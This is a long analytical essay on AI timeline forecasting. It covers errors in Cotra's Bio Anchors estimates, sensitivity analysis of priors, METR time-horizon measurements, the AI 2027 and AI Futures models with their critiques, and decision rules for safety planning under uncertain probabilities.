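Astral Codex Ten's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the forecast at a time when most estimates for AGI ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra had been close on spending and hardware prices, but she had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became about 3 times as efficient. Effective computing power, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of 3.6. *Takeoff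 Speeds Update* (2025) compares recent trends with a later model by Davidson and puts the factors at 12 and 2.5, respectively.

Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress mainly on the OpenAI study of ImageNet that Davidson also used, whose results imply that the compute needed for the same performance halves every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on general abilities to be harder than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the ImageNet benchmark was an easy one.

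GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, so a requirement of 10^35 was 12 orders of magnitude away. If we ignore Cotra's limits and the faster growth she expected before 2025, the number of years needed to reach it is roughly 12 divided by the number of orders of magnitude gained each year.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to cover 12 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates, with algorithms halving the need every 2.5 years | 2.5 times | 31 |
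| The same, but with algorithms halving it every 13 months | 3.5 times | 22 |
| The same, but with algorithms improving 3 times a year | 5.6 times | 16 |
| The growth in effective computing power that Astral Codex Ten reports | 10.7 times | 12 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone roughly halves the wait. Astral Codex Ten adds that the choice of horizon length barely matters by comparison, which seems too strong. At Cotra's rates, moving from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one has nearly as large an effect, lengthening the wait from 23 years to 36. At the faster rate, the same move adds only about five years. Given the growth she expected, Cotra had good reason to worry about the horizon length.

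*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a reply to the retrospective, argues that the computation required for AGI was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it badly wrong. It also objects to averaging the anchors. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from nematode worms, which the reply takes as a sign that the method for producing anchors had lost touch with reality. Astral Codex Ten had argued that removing the highest and lowest anchors hardly changes the forecast, because they cancel out. That shows only that the forecast does not depend on those anchors. The others could share a fault that dropping anchors one by one would never reveal.

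A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* found a possible fault of this kind in Cotra's forecast. Cotra estimated how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain partly by comparing other inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contained little information about the algorithms of 2020.

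*Takeoff Speeds Update* offers some support for the view that Cotra's forecast erred in its estimate of the computation required. It reruns Davidson's model, which originally predicted AI that can automate the whole economy by about 2040. Updating only the growth rates brings that date forward to late 2034. Lowering only the computation required brings it forward to 2032, and making both changes brings it forward to late 2028. The requirement therefore mattered more than growth in that model. However, it was lowered by almost four orders of magnitude based on a guess that AI in 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and that share is hard to measure. The slow estimate of algorithmic progress was a large error in Cotra's forecast, but probably not the only one.

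### Whether the tests had flagged it

Cotra warned that she had spent little time on algorithmic progress. This was the right input to question, and readers could change it in her model, but the stated probabilities did not reflect the warning. The model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as the typical forecast of early 2026.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified one reason about two years after the report came out. The model used single values for the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms, which made its forecast overconfident. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis would have shown these rates to be crucial if Cotra had given them distributions. A Sobol analysis of the model as it stood would not have shown this, because a fixed input contributes nothing to the variance of the forecast.

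Giving algorithmic progress a distribution would have helped, but perhaps not enough. The evidence that Cotra cited included halving times from 13 to 36 months. Varying the halving time across that range moves the wait in the rough calculation between 22 and 32 years, which would have shown that the input was important. But a threefold improvement each year means a halving time of less than eight months, well outside that range.

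Using other people's forecasts would not have fixed this either. Hadshar ran Cotra's model with the median forecasts of 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions. They made these forecasts in 2022, with two more years of evidence than Cotra had. The model then gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with Cotra's roughly 46% by 2050. An analyst who used these forecasts as the alternative case would have extended the range toward later dates, which was the wrong direction.

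### How a sensitivity test can mislead

The ranges in a sensitivity analysis are also priors, and they often get the least scrutiny. In the example of the gap and the speed, narrowing the speed's range from 0.5–2 to 1–1.5 orders of magnitude a year cuts the speed's share of the variance for early arrival from 10% to 1%, although the chance of early arrival stays at 31%. A forecaster who is overconfident about an input will therefore conclude that it doesn't matter. Readers can check for inputs given only a single value, and for ranges whose endpoints are given without a derivation, such as the factor of three on either side of the median for r.

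Correlations between inputs can make a range either too wide or too narrow. Halving the virtual successes in Davidson's model while leaving the first-trial probability at 1 in 100 lowers the forecast for 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%. But someone might have chosen 1 in 100 because it implies about an even chance of AGI within a century. To keep that chance roughly the same after the halving, they would have to raise the first-trial probability to about 1 in 50, and the forecast would then fall only to 8.0%.

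In Cotra's model, ignoring correlations would make the range too narrow. The same investment pays for chips, researchers and larger training runs, so fast growth in one input tends to come with fast growth in the others. The sum of three equally uncertain growth rates (on a log scale) is 1.7 times as uncertain as each one if they are independent, but 3 times as uncertain if they move together.

Any scenario that sets several inputs to extreme values at once is worth checking. Hadshar's most aggressive scenario sets hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress each at a value that forecasters gave only a 5% chance of being too conservative. Hadshar treats the result as one end of a 90% interval, which is right if the three inputs move together perfectly. If they are independent, the chance that all three are at least that extreme is 1 in 8,000.

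A fault in a model's structure is the hardest problem to detect, because it remains when the numbers change. In Cotra's model, the only route to transformative AI is to train a large model with methods like those of 2020 as computation gets cheaper. Yudkowsky objected that if this route was slow, researchers would find another. No choice of inputs fully represents that possibility. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach has appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* responds that one did appear, when developers began to improve results by letting models compute for longer before answering.

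If a conclusion stays the same however the inputs change, it may be robust, or the model's equations may guarantee it. To find out which, forecasters need to build a second model with a different structure. For example, allowing any distribution of arrival dates, instead of a constant yearly chance, raised the upper bound in Davidson's model from 6% to 27%.

### What a forecaster should report

A forecast can be useful for the decision it was commissioned to inform even if its median is wrong. Cotra told Filan that the most important threshold for Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether transformative AI had at least a tens-of-percent chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years. Cotra's report found a plausible case that it did, and faster progress has strengthened that case. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* notes that nearly all versions of the estimate, from aggressive to conservative,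 also gave a high probability of transformative AI this century. Readers who knew which conclusions had held up under the tests could rely on them more than on the median date of 2050.

A sensitivity report should therefore cover the priors, the alternatives and the conclusions. The table lists all three for the chance that software progress accelerates after AI takes over AI research.

| What to report | Example |
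|---|---|
| Every prior, with its scale, range and reasons, and every input held at a single value | r is log-uniform from 0.4 to 3.6. The median comes from adjusted data on computer vision. The width has no derivation. Hardware is constant. |
| Every alternative tried, with its result | Original: 58%. Triangular on the log scale: 65%. Flat in r: 81%. Flat in 1/r: 33%. Flat in 1/r from 0.12 to 12: 11%. With 20% of the weight on any prior: 47% to 67%. |
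| The conclusions that survived, and those that failed | Survived: the chance of acceleration is at least 10%. Failed: acceleration is more likely than not. |

Forecasters should choose the alternative priors before they see the results, and report the results for all of them. Otherwise, they could try ten priors, publish only the four that agree, and make a forecast look more robust than it is.

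## A worked case: priors on the growth of AI time horizons

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a stated success rate. Forecasters have far more data on time horizons than on the yearly chance of AGI or the returns to software research, yet changing a single input can move one forecast built on those data by two decades. Measurements show fairly well how fast time horizons have been growing but little about whether each doubling takes less time than the one before, so the forecaster has to supply a prior for that.

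### How METR measures a time horizon

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the measure for the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then runs an AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

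P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes humans, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and H is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes.

The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and AI agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. The tasks are also cleaner than most real work, because they need no knowledge of an existing project and a computer can score the answers. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours.

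In METR's original data, AI time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the larger set of tasks that METR (2026) later released, the long-run doubling time was 196 days. Recent growth has been faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the larger task set, reports that horizons grew tenfold a year, or doubled every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update also found a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with models such as GPT-6 Astra completing tasks that take a person about a working week.

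The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time is unaffected by an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor, though an error that grows with task length would change it. The reanalysis could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks.

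### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Let τ be the time that the first doubling takes, and let d be the factor by which the time changes from one doubling to the next. The time needed for n doublings is

τ(1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = τ(1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about a thousand. If the first takes six months and the rest take the same time, all ten take 60 months. If each takes 10% less time than the last (d = 0.9), they take 39 months, and if each takes 10% more (d = 1.1), they take 96. If the first doubling instead takes 3.6 months, the November 2026 rate, the totals are 36, 23 and 57 months.

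When d is below 1, the sum never exceeds τ/(1 − d), however many doublings we add. If τ is six months and d is 0.9, this limit is 60 months. The horizon becomes infinite at 60 months, when a trend with a constant six-month doubling time would complete its tenth doubling.

An infinite horizon means that an AI succeeds at least half the time on tasks of any length that people can complete, which does not require unlimited ability. A forecaster who gives d a flat prior centred on 1, intending to favour neither faster nor slower growth, still puts half the probability on this outcome. The table shows what such priors imply if the first doubling takes six months.

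| Flat prior on d | Infinite horizon eventually | Within ten years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.05 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 50% | 45% | 40% |

As with the returns to software research, widening the range out of modesty makes the dramatic outcome look more likely, at least for the dates that matter to a planner. The scale on which the prior is flat matters less here. Over the range from 0.8 to 1.2, a log-uniform prior gives an infinite horizon a 55% chance, and a prior flat in 1/d gives it 60%.

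Whether the horizon becomes infinite also depends on the form of the equation. Suppose the number of doublings per year starts at two and rises by 0.44 every year, which matches the initial acceleration when d is 0.9. Ten doublings then take 43 months instead of 39, and a forecaster could hardly tell the two curves apart over that stretch. But the horizon now never becomes infinite. After five years it has grown about 46,000-fold.

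It is also hard to tell d = 0.9 from a constant trend. If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the horizon doubles three times in 11 months. If d is 0.9, it doubles 3.4 times, which makes it only 1.3 times as long as under the constant trend. After 18 months, the constant trend has produced five doublings, and the horizon with d = 0.9 is three times as long as that trend implies. Measurement error can easily hide the first difference and may hide the second.

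### AI 2027 and titotal's critique

The best-known forecast to use this parameter accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. The supporting model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's trend until it reached the time horizon such a system would need.

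The model put 45% of its weight on faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (d = 0.9), and 10% on slower-than-exponential growth. With a median initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the faster curve reached an infinite horizon 45 months after publication, around the start of 2029. The model also allowed for AI speeding up AI research, which brings that date forward. A flat prior on d centred on 1 would put 50% on faster growth and 50% on slower growth, so the model gave faster growth nearly as much weight as a flat prior does, but slower growth much less.

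In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a critique. One objection was that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI already was. If the starting horizon fell from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and nothing else changed, the curve would reach infinity on the same date, because the formula τ/(1 − d) doesn't include the starting horizon.

The forecasters answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI is. Suppose the doubling that starts at a horizon of 15 minutes takes five months, and each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before (d = 0.9). Starting at 15 nanoseconds would add about 36 earlier doublings, the first of which would take 18 years. AI would then reach an infinite horizon in 181 years instead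 of four.

This fixes the thought experiment, but much of titotal's point still holds. The forecast uses METR's data mainly for the current doubling time, and the rest depends on d, for which the forecasters had no direct measurement.

They defended faster growth with two arguments instead. First, if AI eventually does every task that people can do, its horizon must become infinite, as METR's researchers had also pointed out, but a horizon with a constant doubling time always stays finite. Second, long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another, so going from a horizon of 1,000 years to 2,000 should take less new ability than going from one minute to two.

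The first argument is sound if AI comes to match people at everything, but it implies little about when growth would become faster than exponential. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before AI matched people, and the forecasters granted that this was conceivable. The second argument is about timing, but it is largely an intuition. titotal later asked what could cause the very fast jumps near the end of the curve. With a one-week horizon today, a first doubling of 3.6 months and d at 0.9, the horizon would eventually go from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about nine weeks, which is hardly enough time for chips, data or staff to change much.

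titotal also complained that the model fitted the past badly and that many different curves fit METR's data. The forecasters agreed about the many curves. They traced much of the poor fit to a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on research speed, and fixing it moved the median by nine months. Together with corrections prompted by another critic and a few of their own, this moved one forecaster's median for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of its arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. They paid titotal $500. On the disputed parameter they moved the other way, writing that 45% had been too little weight on faster growth.

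Lifland, one of the forecasters, and titotal also disagreed more broadly about what to do with so much uncertainty. titotal thought a model should have strong conceptual or empirical support before anyone bases decisions on it, and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that this advice is hard to apply without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, or that executives who expect it soon deserve some weight. The first reading implies a 0.3% chance of AGI in the next three years, which few people who call themselves extremely uncertain would accept.

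### How the AI Futures Model handled the parameter

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaced this forecast. It relates the horizon to effective computing power instead of calendar time, so each doubling requires d times as much effective computing power as the last. Horizons might grow faster and faster because each doubling needs less progress than the last, or because AI is speeding progress up. The model separates these two causes, which look alike in calendar time.

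The median for d was 0.92. Lifland had tested this by estimating how hard various increases in the horizon would be, without looking at what the estimates implied for d. Comparing the step from one hour to four with the step from one week to four gave a d of about 0.93, while comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years gave about 0.7. Lifland's intuition was therefore that d falls as horizons lengthen. The team found no better formula of similar simplicity and kept a constant d, rejecting 0.7 partly because it fitted past data poorly. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would become infinite in 51 months with a constant d of 0.93, and in 12 months with 0.7.

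The model's main milestone was the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR later reported that varying d could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. A rough calculation in calendar time gives a similar spread. It assumes that the 80% horizon was one hour in December 2025, that the next doubling took 5.5 months, and that an automated coder needs a horizon of three working years. The automated coder then arrives in early 2028 if d is 0.8, late 2031 if d is 1, and 2046 if d is 1.2.

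The forecasters revised their dates repeatedly during 2026. The table gives their medians for the automated coder.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to new data on horizons. Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The effect of that second change depends on d. If the horizon starts at one hour and the first doubling takes four months, the change brings the automated coder forward by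 more than six months when doublings take constant time, but by only two and a half months when d is 0.92, because the last doublings are so short.

By August the team had stopped relying on horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about whether growth is faster than exponential. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

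The simplest version of the uplift method takes three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

The current uplift is uncertain. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, though staff may well overestimate it. With the other two numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

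Still, these dates are much closer together than 2028 and 2049, partly because so few doublings remain. If each of the 4.2 doublings takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last, the wait is 18 or 25 months instead of 21. The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth matters most when the target is far away or when nobody knows where it is.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be more convincing if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters' medians also differed less than their ranges did. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

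In November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues shifted their focus to the superhuman AI researcher, which they now expect in 2027. None of the simple extrapolations they list uses time horizons. They also reran the AI Futures Model with its existing priors and kept only the simulated runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. The median date for the AI researcher in those runs was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May.

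Keeping only the runs that match the data is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule. But so few runs had reached that speed-up that the result depends on the tails of the priors, which forecasters usually choose with less care than the medians. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the update went in the right direction but puts the probability of this kind of AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically.

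### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by METR in February 2026, presents a model that uses neither d nor the time horizon, because Kwa doubted that anyone could pin down d when the time horizon is so poorly defined. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

The model tracks f, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Let S be the efficiency of software, C computing power and L human labour. The model's two equations are

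rate of change of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

log-odds of f = v × (log(C × S) − log E)

In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating half the tasks doubles the human effort on each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and computing power, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, E is the effective computing power at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly progress turns into automation.

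Kwa gave the uncertain quantities independent triangular priors, based on other models and on asking colleagues. The main ranges were as follows.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI could do in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further improvement (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Labour's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |

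Software initially improved fivefold a year, and computing power grew 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The median date for 99% automation was mid-to-late 2032.

A short calculation comes close to this. Raising f from 37.5% to 99% increases the log-odds by 5.1. With 1/v at its midpoint of 2.85, effective computing power must grow by about 6.3 orders of magnitude. At 13-fold growth a year (5 times 2.6), that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. Changing 1/v to 1.5 or 4.2 moves the date to the end of 2028 or to 2034. Starting f at 25% or 50% moves it by well under a year.

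In Kwa's own sensitivity test, 1/v and β likewise moved the date most, and the other parameters had modest effects. Even a β of 0.9 gave dates around 2034, so dates after 2036 required high values of both. Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

This forecast seems too confident. The triangular priors give zero probability to values outside their ranges, which Kwa called educated guesses. Making the priors independent also lets their errors cancel out, which narrows the forecast. The condition about hitting a wall removes much of the late tail before the calculation starts. Lifland, who leaves that tail in, gave a 10% chance in August that even the automated coder would arrive after 2070.

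The model may also give too little probability to early dates. If AI was making software research 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the figure that Lifland and colleagues inferred for AI progress as a whole, then AI would have to be doing a share f of at least 78% of research tasks, even with the largest α that Kwa's priors allow, 0.35. At the midpoints of the priors' ranges, f would have reached only about 56% by then, and it exceeds 78% only with the combinations of values that give the fastest growth. But METR's estimate was rough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, an f of 46% would be enough, which is well within the model's predictions.

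Dropping d leaves open the question it represented. In Kwa's model, f approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve levels off at 105% by default, so AI reaches full automation at a finite level of capability. The AI Futures Project justifies a ceiling above 100% by arguing that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. With the same v, the AI Futures Model's curve crosses 100% when Kwa's is at 95%. We cannot tell from past research which ceiling is right, because nobody has yet observed a laboratory close to full automation.

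### What the data since have done to the parameter

The first test counted against faster-than-exponential growth. When GPT-5 came out, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared its 80% horizon of 25 minutes with AI 2027's accelerating curve, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. At the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours. If the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was a little under an hour, about a quarter of the curve's value.

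Growth then beat most expectations, although this did not show that doublings were getting shorter. In January, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In November, METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours. That is a little over four doublings from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in about 15 months, or 3.6 months each. The commentary on METR's larger task set gave the same doubling time early in the year. With d at 0.92, the doubling time should have fallen by about a fifth since then. However, both estimates are averages over many models, and METR changed its tasks in between, so the unchanged doubling time is only weak evidence against a d that low.

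The comparison with overall progress fits less well with a d below 1. If capabilities at Anthropic have advanced twice as fast since October 2025, while the doubling time of horizons has shortened only a little, then each doubling has recently required more underlying progress than before, which would mean d is above 1. But the figure for capabilities comes from one company, and the horizons may be too uncertain to show anything about d.

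Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If ability had improved at a steady rate, horizons would have grown quickly while models crossed that range and more slowly afterwards. Growth stayed fast afterwards, so underlying ability probably did start improving faster, though this may have been a single step to a faster constant rate. The same commentary on METR's larger task set includes a forecast that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of spending on computing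 power and companies can no longer expand it so quickly.

### Whether horizons can still be measured

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used at the time. That set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

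This makes it almost impossible to estimate d from the latest models. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Going from 5 hours to 12 in that time implies a doubling time of two months. The ends of the interval imply doubling times of less than three weeks and about two and a half years.

METR has since added longer tasks. But the title of the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) says that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to ...". Timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive, and each doubling of the horizon requires tasks twice as long.

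The choice of tasks matters as much as their length. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's set, and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between METR's tasks and company work is much larger at 80% success, where horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. The comparison uses estimates derived from a general capability index, which may exaggerate the difference. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, a forecaster could be right about d on METR's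 tasks and still predict too early a date for the automation of AI research.

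## Planning for safety when reasonable priors disagree

Three simple priors on the returns to software research, r, put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 33%, 58% and 81%. A planner may not need to choose between them. Suppose a government can prepare for an explosion at a cost C, and that preparing prevents a loss L if the explosion happens. If p is the chance of an explosion, preparing is worth it on average when

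p × L > C, or p > C/L

If preparing costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, the threshold is 10%, and preparing is better under all three priors. If it costs half the loss, the threshold is 50%. Preparing is then better at 58% and 81% but not at 33%, so the government's decision depends on the prior.

The general rule is to find the threshold probability at which the best action changes, then check whether the priors fall on both sides of it. This matters more than how far apart the priors are. Probabilities of 33% and 81% lead to the same action when the threshold is 10%, while 49% and 51% lead to different actions when it is 50%. The size of the loss can also matter more than the prior. If preparing costs 50 and would prevent a loss somewhere between 60 and 1,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 83% down to 5%.

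Many decisions also split into parts with different thresholds. Suppose the loss is 100 and full preparation costs 50, but monitoring and emergency plans prevent half the loss for 15. Their threshold is 15/50, or 30%, so they are worth buying under all three priors. Preventing the other half costs 35, so its threshold is 35/50, or 70%, and only the prior that gives 81% justifies the expense. The planner can buy the first measures now and debate only the rest.

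### Averages, worst cases, regret and delay

When the priors fall on both sides of the threshold, the planner can average them, or keep them separate and choose the action with the best worst case or the smallest maximum regret. The planner may also be able to delay the decision and collect more information.

The table compares three actions when the loss is 100 and preparation costs 50, with no cheap half. A government that waits runs an experiment that shows whether an explosion is coming, and prepares only if it is. But if an explosion is coming, it has a 40% chance of starting before the result arrives. In that case, waiting costs 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 on average.

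| Action | Loss with an explosion | Loss without | Expected loss at 33% | At 58% | At 81% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 33 | 58 | 81 |
| Wait for the experiment | 70 | 0 | 23 | 41 | 57 |

The regret of an action under a prior is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the best action under that prior. At 33%, for example, preparing now has a regret of 50 − 23 = 27.

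| Rule | Prepare now | Do nothing | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average of the three expected losses | 50 | 57 | 40 | Wait |
| Lowest worst-case expected loss | 50 | 81 | 57 | Prepare now |
| Smallest maximum regret | 27 | 31 | 7 | Wait |

If waiting is impossible, all three rules favour preparing. But if preparing costs 70, only the worst-case rule still favours it.

Averaging is the easiest rule to apply, but the result depends on which priors the planner lists. Without the prior that gives 81%, the average falls from 57% to 46%, and under this rule a government that cannot wait should do nothing. An average can also contradict something every forecaster agrees on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* has an example that applies to two forecasters who both think early AGI and an explosion are independent. One gives each event a chance of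 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. The average chance of each event is 1/2. If the events were independent, the chance of both would then be 25%, but the average of the forecasters' chances for both is 28%.

*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) describes the worst-case rule as a standard one for sets of priors. The rule depends entirely on the most pessimistic prior. With the original three priors, a government that cannot wait would pay up to 81 to prepare. Adding the prior that is flat in r from 0.12 to 12, which gives a 93% chance of an explosion, raises this to 93. The rule also protects only against the losses in the table. If a needless pause in AI development could delay medical advances worth 200, preparing could have a worse worst case than not preparing.

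The regret rule depends on both the lowest and highest probabilities in the set. With only two actions, it favours preparing if the cost is below 57, the midpoint between 33 and 81. Widening the set to run from 11% to 93% lowers the limit to 52, so a planner who did so out of modesty might decide against preparing at a cost of 55. Adding another option can also change an action's regret. For example, the maximum regret of preparing rises from 17 to 27 if waiting becomes possible.

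### What information is worth

A free and immediate answer to the question of whether an explosion is coming would let the government prepare only when necessary, at an expected cost of 50p. The answer is therefore worth

min(50, 100p) − 50p

This comes to about 17, 21 and 10 under the three priors, and no experiment on this question can be worth more to the government. This limit is highest when p is at the threshold. If preparing cost only 10, an experiment that could not lower any of the three probabilities below 10% would be worth nothing.

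Waiting for evidence is less valuable if the explosion might come first. If the chance of that is 40%, waiting beats preparing now only when p is below 71%. Planners who think an explosion is more likely therefore have less reason to wait for evidence about it.

Information can harm a planner who applies the worst-case rule to a set of priors. Grünwald and Halpern consider someone who knows that an event has a one-third chance and has to predict whether it will happen. Predicting that it won't is wrong a third of the time. The person then observes something that may be related to the event in any way. Under some priors in the set the observation makes the event certain, and under others impossible, so the range widens from exactly one third to 0 to 100%. The worst-case rule now recommends tossing a coin, which is wrong half the time. A planner with a firm estimate of the chance of an explosion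 could lose it in the same way after seeing a new benchmark whose relevance nobody understood. This planner would do better to ignore the benchmark, whereas a planner with a single prior that reflected their real beliefs would never expect to gain by ignoring free information.

### Walley's near-ignorance model

A set can contain many more than three priors. The statistician Peter Walley looked for one that would express almost complete ignorance but still allow learning. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) explains that Walley required an ignorant person to treat all the possibilities alike, and to give an event the same probability however they divide up the alternatives. Equal probabilities fail the second requirement, as the example of life around Sirius showed. Only a range from 0 to 100% for every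 uncertain event meets both requirements.

Evidence never narrows a range of priors that includes every probability from 0 to 100%, because for any posterior there is some prior that leads to it. Evidence can narrow a more limited range. For example, evidence that is ten times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't would move a range of 33% to 81% to one of 83% to 98%.

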